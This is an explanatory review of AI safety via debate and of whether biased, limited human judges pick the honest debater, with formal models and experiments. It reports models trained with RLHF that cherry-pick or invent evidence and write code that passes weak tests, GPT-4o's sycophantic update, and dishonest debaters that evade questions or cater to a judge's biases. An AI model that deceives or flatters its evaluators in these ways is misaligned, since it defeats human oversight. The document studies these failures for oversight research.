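# Human judges in AI debate: whether people reach correct conclusions despite bias and limited capacity to check

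## Debate between AI systems and the part a human judge plays

AI safety via debate is a method for training and checking AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer or grade by themselves. It is one of several approaches to supervising AI on such tasks, an effort known as scalable oversight. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who in the basic version is a person, reads the exchange and picks the winner. During training, the winning system earns a reward, so after many debates both systems should learn to argue in whatever way persuades the judge.

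Debate depends mostly on the judge. If the judge sides with the more confident speaker, training will teach even very capable debaters to sound more confident. Debate works as its designers hoped only if fallible people usually side with the debater who is right.

### Why people have trouble grading advanced AI

Developers already use human opinion to shape AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard procedure, people rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and then they adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what rating the second model predicts. Training raises the predicted rating, but correctness rises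 with it only as far as people approve of correct answers and reject wrong ones.

Whether human ratings work depends on the task. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Irving and colleagues contrast these with tasks, such as a robot's backflip, that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. Ratings can work for both. They stop working when a person sees the answer, reads the explanation and still cannot tell whether the answer is good, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too hard to follow. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a rater who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will run.

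In an extreme case from November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of code, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts it at 60,000 pages. The organisations that vouched for the proof ran it through Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every logical step, and nobody graded it by reading. Policy summaries and medical recommendations have no such checker, so the final check falls to a human reader.

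Many human mistakes are systematic, and these do more harm than random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many ratings. AISI lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error. A model in training can learn to exploit errors that recur.

Wen and colleagues trained a small language model with RLHF and hired 35 people to check its answers to questions about long passages, with the passage at hand and three minutes per answer. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on which ratings the reward came from, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after, in the version trained on ratings of this same task. The trained model cherry-picked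 or invented evidence. In a parallel experiment on programming, it produced faulty code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write. I would not apply the exact percentages to today's systems, because the models were small and the evaluators had little time to check passages of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments).

A milder version of the same problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the changes to the model's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it partly because users in small trials had liked it, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem and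 that the reward based on clicks probably made it worse.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested committees of three raters on 3,957 safety-related items, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. On the items Sonnet got wrong, the committees were right only 36.7% of the time, and this fell to 20.6% when raters first saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The items were deliberately hard, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and the comparison between assisted and unassisted raters was not a controlled experiment. Still, advice from a single model seems to pull people towards that model's errors, and debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose them.

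### The debate game

Irving and colleagues define the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

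The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters are strictly opposed in step 5 because, if they could earn a reward together for seeming honest, they could collude on false statements that agree with each other.

Training uses self-play, in which copies of one model debate each other, much as game-playing programs improve by playing against themselves. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. A person doesn't have to judge every training debate, because developers can train a model to predict human verdicts, as they do in RLHF. Debate therefore still depends on human approval, but unlike in RLHF, the person approves one side of an argument after the other side has had a strong incentive to find its flaws.

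The proposal illustrates this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. This answer is hard to grade alone because the judge cannot tell whether a better destination exists. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not considered this and now leans back to Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bali again. The exchange continues until one debater can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind and gives up. Stopping as soon as the judge feels sure would be a mistake, since the judge also felt sure after Bob's opening.

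A debater who changes her answer should lose. If Alice had responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was already enough to refute Alaska. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice's only safe opening is the best one, because Bob can beat any other by naming a better one.

This rule keeps debates short. A full case for Bali would cover beaches, climate, season, cost and every reply to every point, forming a tree of arguments far too large to read. A debate follows only one branch, which the debaters choose. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's move but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals, and the result is evidence about the moves. The comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it is, because Go has an exact score, whereas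 many real conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence that overlap. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate may fail on such questions for lack of a good way to combine correlated evidence.

Even the holiday example is demanding for the judge, who has to give up Bali when the passport problem comes up, return to it when the problem goes away, and decide whether to believe the two-week figure. If Bob made up the figure, Alice can object, but the judge must then settle that dispute, and the scheme depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a plain-language account of the proposal, OpenAI compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses and conceded that people might be poor judges, either because even the simplest disputed fact is too hard for them to judge or because they believe what they want to.

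### How experiments measure a judge

To test a judge, experimenters need questions whose answers they already know. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match those answers. Most experiments assign the correct answer to the honest debater and the wrong one to the dishonest debater, regardless of what either believes. In the original game, debaters pick their own answers, but assigning them makes the result easy to interpret. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and training should lead debaters to adopt it.

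The debaters also need some advantage over the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed giving them more knowledge as a stand-in for greater ability, and later researchers have mostly done the same. In this set-up, called information asymmetry, the debaters have read material that the judge cannot see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), for example, debaters read a science-fiction story and quoted short passages from it to a judge who had not read it. But knowledge is only one kind of advantage. Irving, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, asked in what way the debaters know more, since tasks that require reasoning may differ from tasks that require facts. A quotation can supply a fact the judge lacks, but a judge who lacks a skill may not understand the decisive step even when it is shown.

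The simplest way to assess a judge's accuracy in a debate is to compare it with the unaided baseline, the judge's accuracy on the same questions with no debater or adviser. Debate has to beat this baseline to be of any use. When the relevant text is hidden from the judge, the baseline is easy to beat. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in each answer, so guessing would have scored about half. Beating the baseline there shows that the debaters conveyed useful information. When judge and debaters see the same material, the baseline is harder to beat because the judge may already do fairly well alone.

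Experimenters can also give the judge the text. The judge's accuracy with the text serves as a rough ceiling, and the gap between that and the judge's accuracy in debate shows how much the judge loses by relying on what debaters choose to quote.

Neither comparison separates the effect of an opponent from the effect of hearing from someone who has read the text. To separate them, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may question the adviser. They doubled the adviser's length limits so that the judge could receive as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a possibly misleading expert advises a person who cannot check the expert's claims. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

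A little arithmetic helps in reading the 74%. Let *a* be the share of honest advisers whom the judge believes, and *b* the share of dishonest advisers whom the judge believes. With half the advisers on each side,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

A judge would score 50% by believing every adviser or by believing none. An accuracy of 74% means that judges believed honest advisers about 48 percentage points more often than dishonest ones.

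The even split also makes consultancy easy to beat, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out. A real AI adviser is probably right more than half the time. The Google DeepMind study, which used AI models in place of human judges, therefore added open consultancy, where the adviser picks which answer to defend. A judge who believes everything in this setup scores exactly as well as the adviser would alone, so high accuracy may not reflect the judge's ability. A more informative measure is how often the judge accepts an adviser who has picked wrongly. The AI judges accepted those advisers about as readily as the ones who had picked correctly. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more of the right ones.

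Kenton and colleagues set a demanding standard for debate, under which judges must clearly do better with it than unaided and, where there is a text, at least as well as a judge who has read it. Their AI judges did not meet this standard. They did better with debate than unaided when they could not see the text, but debate gave little or no advantage on most other questions. Experiments of this kind use debaters with little or no training on the judge's verdicts, so they show how a judge handles the arguments of current debaters, but not what would happen after long training against that judge.

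### Bias, capacity and the other limits of human supervision

Whether a person can judge a debate between AI systems depends on whether they reach the right answer after hearing both sides, despite their biases and prior beliefs, and on how much argument they can check.

Irving and colleagues raised concerns about both the bias and the limited capacity of human judges in 2018. They worried that a debater could open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that no reply would change the judge's mind. Psychologists use the term belief bias for people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they accept its conclusion, with too little attention to whether the conclusion follows. To illustrate limited capacity, Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference full of terms the judge has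 never seen. They also imagined a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can keep only three in mind at a time. In theory a judge may need to check very little of a long argument, but a human judge has to check that part reliably.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, May 2026) names five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgement is biased and shifts with context; their values differ and conflict; their attention and the amount of work they can do are limited; they reason poorly about counterfactuals; and they can verify only what they have the expertise to check. Bias closely matches the first of these. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and an overlapping group of colleagues, gives examples: an irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer, an arbitrary number can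 pull their estimates towards it, and people often stop searching once they find something good enough. Limited capacity to check involves both attention and expertise, which can fail separately. For example, an expert can understand the subject but lose track of a long debate.

An opponent might help the judge most directly with counterfactual reasoning, which means thinking through what would have happened otherwise. The judge heard only "Alaska" until Bob suggested Bali as an alternative. This helps only if the debaters bring up the alternative that matters.

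The experiments apply least well to questions of contested values, because judge accuracy can only be measured when there is a correct answer. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Quanta Magazine that results from questions with clear right and wrong answers may not extend to grey areas. Irving and colleagues had asked for tests on moral questions where the judge is biased. Such tests need an agreed standard for a good verdict, but the people setting it may disagree as much as the judges do.

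## Why a biased judge might still reach the right answer

A judge who starts with the wrong opinion can still reach the right verdict if the honest debater's arguments move the judge more than the dishonest debater's do. Irving and colleagues based debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest debater this advantage. They left the question of where the claim holds to experiments.

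### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

A debater who defends a false answer has to keep the story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, and the opponent needs only one that doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small, thin rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he can't admit that there is an eye. He says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is one of the blades. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. In informal games the honest player usually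 won.

The judge of the photograph has an easier job than most because they have no prior opinion about it. Other judges have to recognise a flaw when someone points it out, then decide the debate on that flaw even if the same debater's other points still sound good. Irving and colleagues expected some people to resist this. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. A judge may also reject a premise that both debaters accept, and the debaters may never defend it because a debate follows a single line of argument. The opponent also has to be able to find the flaw, so Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of about equal strength.

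*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) starts from a related idea, that the side in the right will generally have more and better arguments available. That side could then win even if questioning doesn't expose lies, but only if the rule for picking the winner rewards having more and better arguments. The paper is about how to choose that rule.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate with an AI judge, an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. When it saw six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then an honest player and a liar each announced a digit and took turns revealing six pixels, and the judge chose between the two digits. It was right 88.9% of the time. The gain comes partly from choosing between two digits instead of ten, although the liar could pick the most convincing of nine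 wrong digits. Accuracy was 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge named any wrong one. The players could not lie about the pixels, so the test covers only misleading selection of true facts.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports debates on questions with no agreed answer, where the closest a debater can come to lying is to argue against its own belief. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which fits the hypothesis. But in side-by-side comparisons, their arguments against their own beliefs got higher quality ratings, particularly for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards clear writing might therefore lean towards the insincere side.

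### A judge who adjusts and a judge who doesn't

Whether the honest side has an advantage depends on how the judge responds to arguments against their own view. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) imagine two judges who are equally biased but respond differently to arguments.

A biased judge might still reach the right answer if they adjust once somebody exposes the bias. An honest debater can then win by pointing the bias out, and a dishonest debater who relies on it takes a risk. The verdicts could end up unbiased even though the judge did not start that way. Similarly, a judge who can check facts but doesn't know which ones to check could still judge correctly, because honest debaters will say where to look.

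Irving and Askell suggest hiring as a place to test whether biased judges can still reach the right answer. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning White-sounding or African American-sounding names to otherwise identical résumés, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. An employer who reads a résumé alone never has to give a reason for rejecting it. In a debate, somebody has to argue against the candidate, and an argument that relies on the name might look obviously racist to at least some judges. Unlike the original employers, though, the judges of a debate would know that they were in an experiment.

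The other judge accepts whatever confirms the bias, including misleading sources, and won't listen to an explanation of why the sources are wrong. The best strategy with this judge is to supply more material that confirms the bias. Irving and Askell warn that a debater trained to win such a judge's approval might be quite malicious, and that debate could leave the verdicts more biased than before. In the debates on questions without agreed answers, models already tended to defend the position that matched the judge's persona over the one they believed.

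Irving and Askell concluded that debate acts as an amplifier, giving strong judges extra reasoning ability and removing some of their biases, but worsening the biases and mistakes of weak judges. If so, debate should work only for judges above some threshold of ability.

They call this only an intuition and give several reasons to doubt it. The range between clear success and clear failure might be very wide. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges would fall short on many. And if there is a threshold, nobody knew which side of it people were on.

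Training might make people good enough at judging debates. Irving and Askell point to research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that brief training in probability improved people's forecasts even one or two years later. They hope researchers can find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research agenda from Google DeepMind, was still calling for human experiments to find out which side of the threshold people fall on. The evidence from AI judges does not show a sharp cut-off. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments in which the verdicts of either a standard AI judge or a deliberately weakened one trained a stronger model. In the shortest format the judge saw only one side's case, a longer format added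 an opponent's critique, and the longest also added a reply to the critique. The reply made no difference to the standard judge. With the weakened judge, each extra turn made the verdicts more reliable, and the longest format brought accuracy nearly up to what the standard judge had achieved with the critique alone. The weakened judge gained more from debate than the standard one, which is the opposite of what would happen if debate simply amplified a judge's existing ability, although the weakened judge may still have been above the threshold.

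The gap in ability between judge and debaters may matter as much as the judge's own ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note that in earlier experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate could lower accuracy both when the AI judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Those results would fit the idea that debate helps when the gap is moderate. However, Carro and colleagues' human judges benefited from debate even though they were probably further behind the debaters than any of the AI judges in the study. Carro and colleagues call the idea of a moderate gap tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

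### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how a judge can start out wrong and still end up right, and how the same judge can get worse. The numbers are made up. It uses log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that lets independent pieces of evidence add up. If the judge gives the true answer a probability *p*, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An even chance is 0, and negative numbers mean that the judge leans towards the wrong answer.

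Suppose the judge gives the true answer a 30% chance, which is −0.85 in log-odds. In each of three rounds the honest debater adds 0.6 and the dishonest debater takes away 0.2. The judge ends at

$$-0.85 + 3(0.6 - 0.2) = 0.35,$$

or 59%, and decides correctly. Now suppose that the dishonest debater takes away 0.8 a round and nothing else changes. The judge ends at −1.45, or 19%, and is more wrong than at the start.

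| Round | Belief in the true answer if the dishonest side takes away 0.2 | Belief if it takes away 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 26% |
| 2 | 49% | 22% |
| 3 | 59% | 19% |
| 10 | 96% | 5% |

The judge's starting belief affects only how long the debate has to be. A judge who began at 5% would need eight rounds of the favourable debate instead of three, but would still reach the same conclusion. Whether the judge's belief rises or falls depends on which debater moves it more in each round. If both move it equally, it stays at 30% however long the debate lasts.

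Irving and Askell's adjusting judge is moved more by the honest side, whose arguments have a strength of 0.6, while their confirmation-seeking judge is moved more by the dishonest side, whose arguments have a strength of 0.8. More rounds move each judge further in the same direction. In this simplest case, debate amplifies the judge's existing tendency, and the direction changes at the threshold where the two sides' strengths are equal. The threshold is sharp only because the strengths stay fixed. Real arguments vary in strength across rounds and questions, and they overlap, so a judge who simply added them up would count the same point twice if a debater reworded it.

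### A formal model of when the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, derive the adding rule for independent evidence as a special case of a more general model. They describe the world as a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. A question asks for the value of some function *f* of those features, also between 0 and 1, so a yes-or-no question has the answer 1 or 0. The game goes as follows:

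1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each states an answer, *a*₁ or *a*₂.
2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time for *N* rounds, so the judge sees 2*N* features.
3. The judge knows how likely each possible world was beforehand, and uses the revealed features to work out the expected value of *f*, written *f̂*.
4. Debater 1 scores

$$|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

and debater 2 scores the negative of this. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

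The debaters in this model never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge can check one feature per debate. They can mislead only by choosing which true things to reveal.

In Kovařík and Carey's model of debate, when the answer depends on no more than *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them alone. The judge's belief then equals the correct answer whatever the other debater has said, so neither debater can gain by giving a wrong answer. A bias in the judge's starting belief does no harm here unless the judge had ruled out the true state of affairs altogether. However, Kovařík and Carey left the study of biased judges to later work, and their judge always draws the right conclusion from each new fact.

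The truth can lose when one side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose the question is whether a bridge passes all ten of its safety checks. It does, but the judge gives each check an even chance, and the debate has three rounds. The honest debater reveals three checks that the bridge passed. The dishonest debater reveals true facts that have nothing to do with the checks. Seven checks are still unknown, so the judge thinks the chance that the bridge passes them all is

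$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 0.8\%,$$

and the dishonest debater wins. With ten rounds, the honest debater could have revealed all ten checks and brought the judge to 100%. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this one unfair.

In the bridge debate, the judge makes no mistakes and neither debater says anything false. Even if every individual lie is hard to defend, the wrong answer can still win because the right one takes too long to establish. Something similar happens with independent evidence when the case for the truth consists of many small points. Suppose that 20 arguments worth 0.2 each support the truth, and three arguments worth 1.0 each support the falsehood. A judge who started at even odds and heard everything would end up 73% confident in the truth. After three rounds, in which each debater uses their three strongest arguments, the judge would be only 8% confident in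 the truth.

Kovařík and Carey describe two other kinds of failure. A dishonest debater can stall by raising an unlikely problem that the honest debater must spend one or more rounds explaining away. On some questions, every new fact reverses the answer, so a confident judge keeps switching sides until the end.

The bridge debate would go differently if the rules made the debaters commit to claims. If the dishonest debater had to name the check that the bridge failed, the honest debater could reveal that check and win in one round. Kovařík and Carey thought that claims of this kind, which an opponent can later prove false, were probably critical to debate's success, and the experiment with digits suggests the same. Later theory relies heavily on this idea. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other points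 out a flawed one to the judge. Following the protocol honestly is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, whereas an earlier kind of guarantee allowed for dishonesty on a small fraction of questions. The protocol still depends on the human judge seeing that the flawed claim is wrong.

### Testing debate with people in every role

We can work out in theory what follows if a judge weighs arguments properly, but not whether people do. In 2019, AI systems could not yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge. The experiment would then be pure social science, testing whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge.

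"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" lists what makes a question suitable for testing debate with human judges. The correct answer should be known, a wrong answer should be plausible, and the debaters should know more than the judge, who should still be able to check some of the facts. The full proof should not fit within the length limit, because a debater who could write it out would not need a debate. The judge should also not be able to spot a liar by human signs such as tone of voice. In the photograph game, a judge could catch human liars by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI liar might not have that difficulty.

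Experts at OpenAI held a few informal debates. In one, on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it, including several people who read only the transcript, identified the honest debater.

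A larger attempt followed at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, much of it using short but confusing physics puzzles. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Free-text debates did not work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the conversation away from the weak part of the argument, and the judge lost track of which objections still stood. Barnes and colleagues wanted to find problems quickly, so they didn't compare judges' accuracy statistically with a baseline. Still, the honest debater often failed to keep the dishonest debater on the flaw in the argument, which the hypothesis depends on. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano later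 describe dishonest arguments whose flaw the honest debater cannot find.

Today's models can argue well enough to act as the debaters in these experiments, and Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides. Testing whether people judge well still requires human judges.

### Corrections and reversals

To test whether the truth has an advantage, an experimenter has to know what each judge believed before the debate. Accuracy afterwards combines two effects, since debate can correct judges who started out wrong and can reverse judges who started out right. Let *p* be the share of judges who start out right, *c* the share of the wrong ones whom the debate corrects, and *r* the share of the right ones whom it reverses. Then

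$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-p)\,c - p\,r.$$

Suppose a debate corrects 40% of the judges who start out wrong and reverses 10% of those who start out right. If half of the judges start out right, accuracy rises by 15 percentage points. If 90% start out right, accuracy falls by 5 points, because many more judges have a correct belief to lose. An experimenter who reported only the change in accuracy would call the debate a success with the first group and a failure with the second, although judges in both groups changed their minds at the same rates.

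The hypothesis predicts that *c* will be larger than *r*. Judges who changed their minds at random would have equal rates, and if most of them had started out wrong, their accuracy would rise towards 50% even though they had learned nothing. To address this, Carro and colleagues had about half of their judges start with a correct general view of the topic and half with a false one. Debate moved far more of the human judges from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

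Counting changed verdicts misses smaller movements. The judge in the illustration who goes from 30% to 49% in two rounds has almost reached the right verdict, but would count as wrong both times. Irving and Askell therefore asked their judges how confident they were before and after reading a debate. Irving and colleagues suggested also asking after individual statements, since a judge who is still changing sides with every statement at the end has not reached a conclusion. Kovařík and Carey add a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If swapping the order of the speakers greatly changes who wins, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

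High correction rates and low reversal rates are convincing only if the dishonest debaters are skilled. Someone chosen at random may argue dishonestly and lose because they lack practice or are reluctant to lie, whereas an AI system in training would have many chances to learn which lies a judge accepts. Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters practise against each other and selecting those who win most often, but they accepted that all of the debaters might miss a better way of lying.

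## Judging answers to questions about a text the judge has not read

Researchers have mostly tested human judges by having them judge answers to questions about a long story that only the debaters have read. This setup meets the main conditions that Irving and Askell set out when they proposed using people as debaters.

Four experiments of this kind with human judges appeared between 2022 and 2024. Arguments did not help the judges in the two from 2022, but judges in the two later experiments picked the right answer in more than 80% of debates.

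### The questions and the quotations

All four experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. Each question has four possible answers, of which the researchers kept the right one and a tempting wrong one. Most of the texts are old science-fiction stories, so a judge can rarely work out the answer from general knowledge.

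When QuALITY's creators checked their questions, they let some readers see the text for only 45 seconds and gave others as long as they wanted. The later debate experiments used only questions that most of the timed readers got wrong and all of the untimed readers got right. These questions have clear answers that take a proper reading of the story to find, though a few official answers are still debatable. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards whether the official answer was correct, and estimated from the replies that even a judge who had read the story would score only about 92.5%.

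Debaters support their arguments with quotations, and the software marks the ones that match the story word for word. A judge can therefore trust that the quoted words appear in the story. But the software checks nothing else, so a debater can leave out the next sentence even if it changes the meaning.

### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers. Each writer read a story, argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters, and chose one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because they are harder to defend.

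The judges were 194 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Unlike the judges in later experiments, they could look at the story, but only for 90 seconds. Over three rounds, they rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and no judge saw the same question twice.

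The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions, which the researchers grouped by how they had picked the wrong answer. In a survey afterwards, judges who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who said they hadn't, but those who said they had read the arguments were not. A quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the result, since changing the limit to 60 or 120 seconds in a pilot made little difference, and most judges finished early.

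Parrish and colleagues thought the problem might be that the two arguments never answered each other. For a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they paid professional writers to reply to each of the existing arguments. They kept only the more accurate half of a group of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges could again look at the story. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the replies, using a slider whose middle position meant "abstain".

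The payment scheme first made it worth answering when a judge was at least 60% sure. When judges saw only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. When they also saw arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time after the openings and 72.2% after the replies. At the first stage, they were wrong slightly more often with arguments (20.4%) than without them (17.1%). None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers raised the threshold to 75%, judges abstained more, and the arguments still made no difference. The experiment had only 16 judges, so it could easily have missed a small benefit, but probably not one as large as the later experiments found.

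One of the questions shows how a quotation can fail to settle a dispute. A spaceship run by a machine is carrying a group of people to the machine's masters, and the question asks what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the line in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest writer argued that only bounty hunters would insist on this. The honest writer correctly replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove this. A judge has to either decide whether to believe the honest writer or search the story.

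### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

A debate began with the judge giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that they took turns. Each turn had a limit of 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Between rounds the judge could ask questions or tell the debaters what they still needed to show, and had to give updated probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge also decided when to stop. There was no time limit, but every extra round cost the judge a little. If *p* is the probability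 that the judge finally gave to the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

A judge who stopped immediately at even odds would score −1. Ignoring the points deducted for extra rounds, a judge who ended 90% sure of the right answer would score about −0.15, and one who ended 90% sure of the wrong answer about −3.3. Judges therefore lost far fewer points by reporting uncertainty than by being confidently wrong. They earned an hourly wage regardless of their score and competed on a leaderboard.

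Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies, where dishonest advisers fooled them 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The consultancy average was worse than the score they would have received by giving even odds and stopping at the start.

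The evidence for the ten-point difference is fairly weak. The *p*-value was 0.04, or 0.049 after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges. The team also added consultancy partway through the project, so the mix of participants differed between the two conditions. The judges varied a lot in skill. Two of them judged 36 debates between them and were right every time, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time.

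Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the debaters and the advisers, with people still judging. Accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, so having an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 was poor in both roles. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated its earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people, and it rarely responded to its opponent. As an adviser, it lied so badly that judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

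### AI debaters and trained judges

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from AI debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, a successor to the version Michael and colleagues had used, to write 16 drafts of every argument. Another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the draft most likely to persuade a judge. In each of three rounds, debaters could write up to 150 words each in a debate, and the consultant could write up to 300 in a consultancy, so judges read at most 900 words in either condition.

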